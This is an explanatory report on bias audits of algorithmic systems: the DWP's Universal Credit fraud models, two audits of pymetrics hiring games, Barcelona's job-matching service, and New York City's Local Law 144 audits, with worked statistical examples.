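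The IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, also visited the department and discussed classified information that it can't describe. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA accepts that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and finds that EU citizens face no increased risk of disadvantage. But leaving out nationality doesn't rule out unequal outcomes, since the Dutch formula didn't use ethnicity either. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the ratio of 2.27, unless EU citizens differ from other foreign nationals or a referral doesn't count as a disadvantage. The IMA lists the department's transparency record among its outside assurances, but the department had withheld 17 fields of that record, and the part on impact repeats the department's own assessment.

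MPs have also had little success in getting figures. In October 2026 Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and at what rates by protected characteristic. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the department's answer that it doesn't use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That may be accurate, since the advances model refers requests to a caseworker for review, but it let the department avoid giving any figures.

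The National Audit Office made six recommendations to the department in October 2025, none of them about fairness. A few months earlier, in *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025), it had recommended that central government encourage public bodies to report how these tools affect different groups. The table compares the six recommendations with later evidence, mostly from the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026).

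| Recommendation to the DWP | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finalise how to carry out its fraud strategy, and report on progress | Its annual report describes work to reduce overpayments |
| Review its controls and fix or remove weak ones | Under way, with Universal Credit as the test case |
| Improve the quality of its data | Still overpaid £62 million by overlooking income from other benefits, down from £73 million |
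| Explore new technology, considering its cost-effectiveness | Testing another model |
| Return overpayments to the pre-pandemic rate of 3.1%, and gather evidence on cost-effectiveness | Rate of 3.2% and a new target of 2.8% by 2028-29, but no cost for the advances model as of April 2026 |
| Extend checks to other benefits | Has introduced reviews of Pension Credit claims |

The department has acted on most of the recommendations, but the work is unfinished. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee called the 2.8% target unambitious, according to Beyond the Vote's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2026).

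The new model could matter more to claimants than the old one because a review is more intrusive than a check on an advance. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department is testing the model to choose existing claims for review, again with staff making all the decisions. Until now, the department has used simple rules and random selection to choose these claims. Claimants under review face a telephone interview and have two weeks to send evidence. If they miss the deadline, their benefit can be suspended.

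The existing rules could be improved. In 2024-25 reviewers found something wrong in 20% of cases, compared with 24% in the random sample the department uses for its fraud statistics. The department says the two figures aren't comparable, because the reviews look for large errors while the sample counts any error of 10p or more. Even so, roughly 740,000 reviews that year found nothing wrong. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, based on internal documents, reports that the department had already found disparities in several pilot models. This time it could publish such results before the model goes live.

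## Hiring scores: one vendor audited twice, and one public job service

pymetrics, an American company that sells hiring software, gave two teams of university researchers far more freedom than outsiders get from the British benefits department, which decides what they learn about its models. The first team read the company's code in 2020 and reported that it tested its models against the four-fifths rule as it had promised. The second team analysed four years of scores for real applicants and found that about one position in ten failed the rule for Black applicants. Both findings can be right, because the first team checked a test that pymetrics ran in advance and the second measured the scores applicants later received.

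pymetrics screens applicants with short online games, which it says measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. To build a model for a job, it asks at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that job to play the games. It then trains the model to tell their style of play from that of other people in its database. The outcome label is therefore resemblance to people who already have the job. On average the models recommend 58% of applicants for a position. Positions attract about 2,400 applications each, so a recruiter is unlikely to look at the rest.

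### The first audit: checking the code

pymetrics paid a team from Northeastern University to do the first audit, which makes it a second-party audit. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), set out five questions and answered them mainly by reading the code and trying to break it.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly to two sexes and five racial groups? | Yes |
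| Do the models use race or sex as an input? | No, pymetrics uses them only to test finished models |
| Could an employer get a biased model approved by supplying doctored data? | The auditors tried and failed |
| Could a careless or dishonest employee release a biased model? | The software allowed it, but staff had to complete a checklist of over 100 questions and get a second data scientist's approval |
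| Do assumptions made in preparing the data distort the bias test? | Not noticeably |

The last question was mostly about missing data. When a player skips part of a game, pymetrics fills the gap with the median value for all players. Some racial groups had more gaps than others, and typical play also differed between groups, so the median could have misrepresented some groups more than others. The auditors filled the gaps in other ways and repeated the bias test. The model still passed, even at a threshold that only the top fifth of applicants would reach.

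The auditors could do this for only one model, because pymetrics had given them the completed code for seven models but the data for just one. The company chose five of the seven at random from its recent work and picked another because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias test.

The team knew that taking the company's money would raise doubts. The payment was a grant to the university, paid in full before the auditors delivered their findings. They published the contract and budget, kept the right to publish unfavourable results, and gave pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem before they made it public. They also didn't tell the company in advance which tests they would run. The contract protected trade secrets, and the auditors blanked out a section on model training in their original report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues),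 at the company's request. Four of the later paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though according to the paper those four did not alter the audit's methods or results.

These terms protected the auditors' findings better than their freedom to choose what to examine. The auditors agreed beforehand not to challenge the company's choice of the four-fifths rule, and not to test combined groups such as Black women. They also didn't examine whether the games measure anything useful or predict performance at work, which they felt was outside their expertise as computer scientists. pymetrics showed them a confidential presentation of its own validation studies, and they urged the company to publish the results.

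Wilson and colleagues also left out the company's yearly checks on models already in use, which was a serious gap. Before a model was used, pymetrics tested it on a "bias group", usually more than 10,000 past players with equal numbers from each racial group. The people who apply for a particular job may play differently. The team concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit, subject to these limits. The later paper describes the yearly checks as a reasonable safeguard if the bias group proved unrepresentative, but the team had not tested them. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examines early hiring audits and the incentives behind them, and argues that auditing alone will not produce accountability.

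### The second audit: four million applications

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) used records instead of code in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. pymetrics gave them 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

Their contract, which they published with the paper, gave pymetrics 30 days to read a draft and remove confidential information, but not findings. The company could also delay publication for another 30 days to file a patent. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problem and have its efforts described in the paper. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, so pymetrics could have stopped the analysis, but it could not have stopped the researchers from publishing results they already had.

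The contract also barred them from sharing the data and required them to delete it when their access ended, which was scheduled for 31 December 2025. Unless the two sides extended the agreement, outsiders can't repeat the analysis the way Barenstein did with ProPublica's COMPAS data.

For each position, the researchers compared every racial group with the group that the model recommended most often. A position failed if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was also statistically significant, with a z of at least 1.96. This z measures the gap between two selection rates in units of the variation that chance would produce:

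z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates of the two groups, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. Suppose a model recommends 70% of one group and 50% of the other, which gives an impact ratio of 0.71. With 100 applicants in each group, z is 2.9 and the position fails. With 30 in each, the impact ratio is the same but z is 1.6, so the position does not fail.

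| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions together | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Impact ratio, all positions together | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Failed, before correction | 75 (8.5%) | 136 (17.6%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| Failed, after correction | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |

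The impact ratios in the table are calculated from the selection rates above them. All are well over 0.8, which agrees with an earlier study by pymetrics' own researchers, but the position-level results look very different.

Bommasani and colleagues corrected for running 772 tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions it identifies. The Bonferroni correction, used in the study of Dutch student grants, would miss many real problems with this many tests because it is designed to prevent even one false alarm.

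The Benjamini-Hochberg correction uses p-values. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Suppose an auditor tests five positions and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30. The auditor ranks them from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with its rank, from 0.01 for the first to 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 for the rest. The third is the last to fall within its limit, so the first three count as significant. Four would count with an uncorrected limit of 0.05, and only one would count with the Bonferroni correction, which sets a limit of 0.01 for all five.

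The lower, corrected figures are the safer guide to how common the problem is. But the researchers point out that the uncorrected figures may still matter to a regulator, because it might investigate a single employer. Even the corrected figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers compared each group with whichever group did best at that position, and the top group's lead is often partly due to chance.

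The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions that the researchers could test for Black applicants, not of all 1,746. They left out any position where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. The 82 failing positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, gives 26% as the share of applicants rather than of applications.

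Most of the failures were probably by a wide margin. Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the failing positions and would have received 11,513 more recommendations if the models had selected them at the same rate as the most selected group, an average gap of 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 recommendations on 115,317 applications, or 25 points.

Failures were more common in some occupations than in others. After correction, 8 of 48 computing and mathematical positions failed for Black applicants, compared with 2 of 64 in sales. As a group, the computing positions would still pass, with an impact ratio of 0.81. An auditor who grouped jobs by occupation would have found a failure only in architecture and engineering, where the researchers had at most a dozen positions to test.

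Failing the four-fifths rule does not prove illegal discrimination, because an employer can defend a test that predicts job performance. The rule also has no legal force outside the United States, and many of the positions were in other countries. London was the applicants' most common city.

### How totals hide bias

A total can look fair even if no single position is. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for each of two jobs:

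| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Job 2 | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, but their combined results meet it perfectly. If job 1 is in finance and job 2 is in a warehouse, group A applicants wrongly rejected by the finance model don't benefit from the warehouse model favoring their group.

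Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that this is roughly what happened at pymetrics. Judging by the published numbers, dilution probably mattered too. White applicants fell below four-fifths of the best group's rate in only 4 positions after correction, so few positions reversed the disparity found in the 82, and most were fairer than those 82. The 11,513 missing recommendations would by themselves have raised the overall selection rate for Black applicants from 52.5% to about 60%, higher than the rate for white applicants.

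Totals can also make a fair system look biased. Suppose a system recommends 70% of applicants from every group for one job and 30% for another. If three-quarters of group A apply for the job with the lower rate and three-quarters of group B apply for the other, the overall rates are 40% for A and 60% for B, a ratio of 0.67. Testing each position separately avoids both errors, but it requires enough applicants per position. The second team could use this method because the vendor had handed over everything at once.

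pymetrics continued to publish totals. In July 2025 the firm BABL AI passed the same platform in an audit for New York's law on hiring software. According to pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, every impact ratio for 2024 was above 0.9, and Black applicants had the highest selection rate of the main racial groups, at 59%. The models may have improved since 2022. But the 2024 totals would look much the same if some positions still failed badly. They also exclude 317,513 applicants of unknown race, about two-thirds of the total.

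### Applicants whose race nobody recorded

Bommasani and colleagues had nearly the same problem, because 60% of the applicants in their data had no recorded race. pymetrics had told the first auditors that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey. Employers decide whether pymetrics may give applicants the survey, so many of those with no recorded race may never have seen it.

The researchers chose not to guess anyone's race, and had no names to guess from anyway. They expect their results to understate the harm, since some applicants they couldn't count must have applied to failing positions, and some positions they couldn't test must have failed. The number of people affected is surely higher than they could count, but the percentage of positions that fail may not be higher than they found. The employers who allow the survey may differ from the others, perhaps because they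 take discrimination more seriously, and the applicants who answer it may differ too. Applicants answer after playing the games and without having seen a result, so rejection can't have put them off.

### Why the models disadvantaged some groups

The models had no access to an applicant's name or race. Bana guesses that some styles of play act as proxies for race. One game measures risk tolerance with balloons that players pop, and she notes that someone in poverty may approach risk very differently from someone who has never missed a meal. She also points out that the models learn from an employer's existing staff, who may not be diverse. She doesn't describe either explanation as proven, and the data can't show whether either is correct.

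It's also unclear why the company's own checks didn't prevent the failures. Some models may have passed narrowly on the bias group and then failed with real applicants. pymetrics told the first auditors that it retired any model that failed a yearly check. It may have retired some of these models after they had screened thousands of people, or the way it ran the checks may have missed the failures.

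Neither team tested whether the games predict who will be good at a job. Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage, whatever their scores, and see how they do. This is similar to the random checks in Sweden.

### Rejected by every employer

pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and uses them again for 330 days. An applicant who approaches two of its clients in that time may think of these as two separate chances. But the same 12 games feed every model, and 42 of the models served positions at more than one company. Two employers with the same model give an applicant exactly the same score.

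Bommasani and colleagues counted how often applicants were rejected from every position they applied for. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. If each position had independently had the average rejection rate of 42%, about 3% would have been. Among people who applied for exactly ten, 4% were rejected from all ten, far more than chance would produce. However, only 522 people applied for ten positions, so that 4% is only about 20 people. About 84% of applicants applied only once.

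Because a pymetrics model always gives the same score for the same game results, the researchers could test what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52. When the researchers limited applicants to jobs that similar people had applied for, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, whereas 10 would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

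Rejections are clearly correlated in the data. It is harder to tell whether shared software is the cause, because weak applicants should expect more rejections even from employers that use different methods. To address this, the researchers compared their results with an experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the rate of total rejection was about what independent decisions would produce.

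This comparison is weaker than it looks. Real applicants vary, but Kline's team designed its résumés to be equally appealing, so there were no weak applicants for every employer to turn down. A fairer comparison would follow real people through companies that use different vendors, with a separate measure of how suitable those people were. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such measure.

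Harver, which has owned pymetrics since 2022, did not respond to a request for comment on the study, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The researchers worry that their findings will make other vendors less willing to share data. They suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access to data, as the EU does with very large online platforms.

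### Barcelona's job service, from vacancy to shortlist

Both pymetrics audits stopped at the software's recommendation. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, tried to follow the whole process at Barcelona Activa, the city's development agency, which matches registered job seekers with vacancies. The data cover about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022. The process has seven stages:

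1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to one of its analysts.
3. The analyst turns the vacancy into search terms and keeps no record of them.
4. The analyst searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, which can filter candidates by sex and age. Nobody records which filters the analyst used.
5. TalentClue returns the matching profiles, and nobody records which candidates it left out.
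6. The analyst chooses a shortlist without written criteria.
7. The employer interviews and hires. The agency doesn't routinely collect the outcome.

TalentClue didn't tell the agency or the auditors how it matches and ranks candidates, or whether it had ever tested for bias. So the agency can't tell whether a disparity comes from the platform, its own analysts or the candidate pool.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting looked less equal when the audit separated results by type of job and candidate. The ratios below are calculated from the published rates.

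| Vacancies or candidates | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.78 |

Women did as well as men for part-time and badly paid jobs but worse for better ones. The service also matched women with vacancies whose minimum salary was on average €1,147 lower than for those matched with men. The gap persisted within 15 of 20 sectors, so differences in the fields where women and men work don't fully explain it.

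These are good reasons for the agency to investigate, but they don't show that anyone treated equally qualified people differently. The data contain nothing on candidates' qualifications, skills or experience, and 24% of records don't give a gender. Candidates' preferences could help explain the full-time gap, because an analyst who knows that someone wants part-time work may take that into account. Galdón-Clavell argues that preferences can't explain the gap because analysts choose the matches.

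The salary comparison also covers only part of the data. Men's overall shortlisting rate was 11.9%, higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands, so many vacancies must have had no salary on record. The same person can appear in many pairings, so the results are less certain than tests on hundreds of thousands of entries make them seem.

Some of the other findings are less reliable. No one aged 55 or over appears in the data, though this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The paper's abstract presents this as exclusion, but the text acknowledges that someone may have removed older people from the dataset. A complete absence over five years at a public job service looks more like a data problem. The paper also reports that the agency forwarded 0.077% of the 242 candidates from outside the EU to employers. That is less than one person, so at least one of the figures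 must be wrong. The 3.5% shortlisting rate for candidates who were non-binary or gave another gender is based on only 285 entries.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%, which would shrink the gap in points even if nothing else changed. But the ratio of the lower rate to the higher improved too, from roughly 0.7 to almost 0.9, assuming there were about as many women as men in each year. So an auditor who looked only at total shortlisting rates would have flagged a problem in 2017 and found little wrong in 2022.

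Galdón-Clavell concludes that organisations should supplement occasional audits with continuous monitoring, supported by independent evaluators. The data support monitoring, though Eticas, which conducted the audit, earns money from evaluation. The EU research programme that funded the work restricted it to bias and fairness, so it included no comparable test of privacy or reliability. The paper acknowledges Barcelona Activa's cooperation but doesn't report what the agency changed. The paper's most practical advice is that public bodies should demand access to a vendor's documentation and test results before they sign a contract, because they have much less bargaining power afterwards.

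### When a language model reads the résumé

Stanford HAI notes that vendors are now building hiring tools with language models. These tools raise a repeatability problem that the pymetrics games didn't have. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it may score the same résumé 72 one time and 78 the next. An applicant whose average score is at the threshold would then pass about half the time.

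Auditors need repeated runs to measure this variation and to test for bias by changing only the name on a résumé and comparing the scores. Suppose repeated scores for one résumé have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the model favours one name by 2 points. With one run per name, the random difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 7 points, which hides the bias. If the auditor averages 100 runs per name, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.7 points, and a 2-point gap becomes detectable. The auditor would still have to repeat the comparison with many résumés, since a model might favour a name for one job and not for another.

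A vendor can reduce the variation by turning down the randomness or averaging several runs. This makes the score more reliable but doesn't remove a preference for certain names. It also brings back the problem pymetrics applicants faced, because if a model always gives a résumé the same score, an applicant it rejects at one company will be rejected at every other company that uses it in the same way.

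## New York's compulsory bias audits: the law, the reports and the enforcement

pymetrics could choose whether to show researchers its data. In New York City, an employer that relies heavily on hiring software has to obtain an independent audit for race and sex bias every year and publish the results. The city began enforcing this rule, Local Law 144, in July 2023, and no government had previously required bias audits of commercial scoring systems. Researchers who went looking for the audits found few, and most of those say little about how any one employer's applicants fared. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, called the city's enforcement ineffective.

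### Which tools and employers the law covers

The city council passed the law in November 2021 and left the details to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) contains the statute, the department's final rule and its answers to common questions. The rule took effect on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools*.

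The law covers a tool only if it produces a prediction or classification, such as a job-fit score, and a computer helped choose its inputs and their weights. A points list that a manager writes by hand is exempt, no matter how unequal its results are.

The employer must also rely on the output in one of three ways:

- It considers nothing else.
- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
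- It uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

An employer that bases 40% of its decision on a score, 30% on an interview and 30% on references therefore needs an audit. If it raises the interview to 40% and cuts references to 20%, it no longer needs one, even though the score still counts for 40%.

The law applies to jobs based at least part of the time in a New York City office, to fully remote jobs attached to one, and to employment agencies located in the city. It covers hiring and promotion, from early screening to the final choice. It doesn't cover software that searches a résumé database for people to invite to apply, because those people haven't yet applied for a specific job. Employers can therefore use such software without an audit, even if it keeps some groups from hearing about a vacancy.

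The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for the audit, but a vendor may commission one and share it with its clients. The auditor can't have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, can't work for the employer or vendor during the audit, and can't have a financial interest in either. An audit fee evidently doesn't count as such an interest, since the department allows vendors to arrange audits of their own tools. The department doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them, and it leaves unspecified most of what proposed standards for auditors cover.

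### What the auditor must calculate

For a tool that selects people or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for 23 groups taken from a federal reporting form: two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and the 14 combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. The first pymetrics audit didn't test such combinations. The law doesn't require tests by age or disability.

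In the rule's worked example, employers select 412 of 797 White applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. The selection rates are 52% and 44%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. Only one of the 23 ratios is below 0.8, the 0.79 for Native American women, of whom 7 of 17 are selected. If the employers had selected one more of these women, the ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor could also have left this ratio out, because the rule makes it optional for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but would still have to publish the group's numbers and explain the omission.

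For a tool that gives each person a score, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and then calculates the share of each group that scored above it. Under the rule, this share is the group's scoring rate. The impact ratio is a group's scoring rate divided by that of the highest-scoring group.

The example for scoring tools is an imaginary test of "culture fit" with 168 applicants. Four of the seven racial groups have ratios below 0.8, and the lowest is 0.58, for White applicants. Some of the combined groups are very small. Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men scored above the median, which ties them for the highest rate. If the fourth had too, their rate would have become the benchmark, and every other combined group's ratio would have fallen by a quarter. The rule doesn't require a significance test, which could show readers that a difference based on so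 few people may be due to chance. The group is also just too large for the 2% exemption, at 2.4% of applicants.

An audit should normally use records of real applicants. An employer can rely on records pooled from several employers if it contributed some of its own or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for what the rule calls a "statistically significant bias audit", the auditor can use test data instead. Statisticians apply significance to a difference between groups, not to an audit. The department hasn't defined the phrase, which leaves the auditor to decide whether there are enough records.

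Auditors aren't allowed to infer anyone's race or sex, so they can't estimate race from surnames and addresses, as US regulators have done for car loans. An employer that doesn't ask applicants about their race may therefore end up with an audit based on test data.

### What employers must publish, and what they can ignore

Before using the tool, the employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the date it will start using the tool, and each group's number of applicants, rate and impact ratio. It must also state how many people the audit left out because their race or sex was unknown. This information must stay in the employment section of its website until six months after it last uses the tool.

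Employers must tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that they will use such a tool and which characteristics it will assess. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process or an accommodation, but the rule expressly allows an employer to refuse an alternative unless another law requires one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates this provision by describing it as a right to opt out.

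The law sets no pass mark for the audit. According to the department's guidance, it "does not require any specific actions based on the results", so an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

An employer might still be breaking another law. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that an employer can be liable if an AI system has a discriminatory impact on a protected group. To defend itself, the employer would need specific evidence that the tool is job-related and necessary for the business, and that no less discriminatory practice would serve the same need. This liability matters more now that federal agencies are abandoning the four-fifths rule. The department that enforces the audit law refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

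### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a breach

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers in the law's first months. They found that 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) had posted a notice to candidates.

The study doesn't show how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. Some probably used no hiring software, or gave it too little weight for the law to apply. Some may have sent their notices by email or post, which the rule allows. Others may never have heard of the law, may still have been looking for an auditor, or may have decided to keep a completed audit private. In every case, an outsider sees only a website without an audit, a situation Wright and colleagues call null compliance.

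Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers have also responded by giving up the tools, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law, so they too have no audit to post. It is unknown whether their applicants are better off, because no one is required to audit the human decisions that replaced the software.

Employers have good reasons not to publish an audit. It could help someone bring a discrimination case, which can cost far more than the fines, and no federal agency has promised to protect employers who publish unflattering figures. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unaudited use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year, which is 365 days at the top rate. That may be too low, because failing to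 notify a candidate is a separate violation under the statute.

The published audits that Wright and colleagues examined contained 386 impact ratios, and 96% of them were above 0.8. Employers with worse results may have kept them private or reduced the weight of the score until the law no longer applied, so the published audits can't show how common bias is among hiring tools in general.

### What 116 audits contain

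Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, carried out a longer search. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours over 18 months looking through careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They found 44 reports published by 31 organisations between July 2023 and November 2024. Many reports covered several tools or jobs, so together they contained 116 audits. The city kept no central register, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the old one was lost unless somebody had saved a copy.

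Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% of them use software to track applicants. This gap proves little, because tracking software doesn't necessarily score anyone. The annual audit requirement gives a somewhat better test of compliance. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool, but it seems unlikely that all did.

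Many of the reports lacked basic facts. The researchers couldn't find the date an employer started using the tool in 86% of audits, although the law requires that date. They couldn't identify the job in 62%, but the law doesn't require audits to name it. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1. That should be impossible under the rule, because each group is supposed to be compared with the highest-scoring one. Auditors apparently disagreed about which groups were eligible for that comparison.

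At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of audits. This is compatible with the earlier finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because a full audit includes 23 ratios. If each had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 61% of audits would contain at least one such ratio. This calculation is only illustrative, since the ratios in an audit aren't independent and the two samples differ. With so many ratios in each audit, a single low one is weak evidence against a tool, especially if the group is small.

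Every low ratio involved race, either alone or combined with sex. Gerchick and colleagues also looked separately at each set of results, such as one tool's ratios by race. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-White group was selected at less than four-fifths of the rate for a White group. The rest had no clear pattern.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, data on race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Under the rule, auditors must count these applicants but exclude them from the rest of the analysis.

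Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men, 45 of 100 women and 20 of 100 people whose sex is unknown. The published impact ratio is 45/50, or 0.90. The table shows how the ratio would change if the auditor knew everyone's sex.

| The 100 unknown applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rule requires | 50/100 = 50% | 45/100 = 45% | 0.90 |
| Half men and half women, selected equally often | 60/150 = 40% | 55/150 = 37% | 0.92 |
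| All women | 50/100 = 50% | 65/200 = 32.5% | 0.65 |
| All men | 70/200 = 35% | 45/100 = 45% | 0.78 |
| The 20 selected are men, the 80 rejected are women | 70/120 = 58% | 45/180 = 25% | 0.43 |

If all of the unknown applicants are men, the tool disadvantages men instead of women. The last row shows the worst case, which is very unlikely. But an auditor who has only the published figures can't rule out any ratio from 0.43 to 1 (perfect equality).

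Gerchick and colleagues had even less to work with, because the law doesn't require audits to report how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. They therefore calculated the widest range for one group at a time. If a group has A known applicants, of whom the tool selected S, and there are x unknown applicants, then:

S/(A + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (S + x)/(A + x)

Both limits assume that every unknown applicant belongs to the group. The lower limit assumes that all of them were rejected, and the upper limit assumes that all of them were selected. For the women in the example, the limits are 45/200 (22.5%) and 145/200 (72.5%). Dividing both by the men's 50% selection rate gives an impact ratio between 0.45 and 1.45.

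By this method, 70% of the impact ratios they could examine might be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Both percentages count ratios that could be below 0.8, so they are a reason to distrust a clean result but not evidence of widespread bias. For the smallest groups, such as Native Hawaiians, even a little missing data meant that the ratio could take almost any value.

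Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also publish the selection rate of the unknown applicants. This would take almost no extra work, since the auditor already has the data. In the example, the tool selects 20% of the unknown applicants and almost half of everyone else, which ought to prompt questions about who the unknown applicants are. If it had selected 47 of them instead of 20, who they were would matter much less to the impact ratio, which would be 0.92 if they were all women and 0.93 if they were all men.

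Missing data also limits the audit that pymetrics published in 2025, which left out about two-thirds of applicants.

### Other employers' data, or invented data

About 75% of the reports used records of real applicants. Those records could come from any mix of employers and jobs, and the rule doesn't require a minimum share from the employer that publishes the audit. So an employer with a few hundred applicants can rely on an audit of many thousands of other people. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data was the employer's own.

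Pooling can hide bias in individual jobs, as the pymetrics data showed. It also combines employers that use the same tool with different thresholds. If one employer rejects only the lowest-scoring tenth of applicants and another interviews only the top tenth, their average does not reflect the results at either employer.

The researchers found identical results in several employers' audits. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to come at least partly from the same analyses. DCI Consulting Group conducted all the audits with duplicate results. The duplicates may be legal, since the rule allows pooling, but a job seeker can't use them to tell these employers apart.

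Another 16% of the reports used test data, and the researchers couldn't identify the type of data in the remaining 9%. Some auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores give every group the same chance of being above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 in any large sample, whatever the real tool does. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. The department has set no requirements for test data beyond an explanation of where it came from, to allow for "flexibility and development of best practices".

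Some auditors and vendors made strong claims on this basis. One audit that used only test data had a dashboard showing every result in green. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed", including in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect. This may be partly because clients can choose not to publish a failing audit.

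### Above the median is not the same as hired

The scoring rate has a different weakness. It treats everyone above the median as successful, whereas employers choose their own thresholds.

Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit reports an impact ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, a ratio of 0.25 that the audit would not show.

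The measure can also exaggerate a problem. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women score above the median, the published ratio is 0.67. But an employer that rejects only the bottom tenth might advance 92 of the men and 88 of the women, a ratio of 0.96.

How much this matters depends on how selective an employer is. The pymetrics models recommended 58% of applicants on average, so the median is a fair approximation of their cutoff, but it is a poor one for an employer that receives thousands of applications and interviews a few dozen people. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities along the whole range of scores. A simpler improvement would be to require the impact ratio at the threshold the employer uses.

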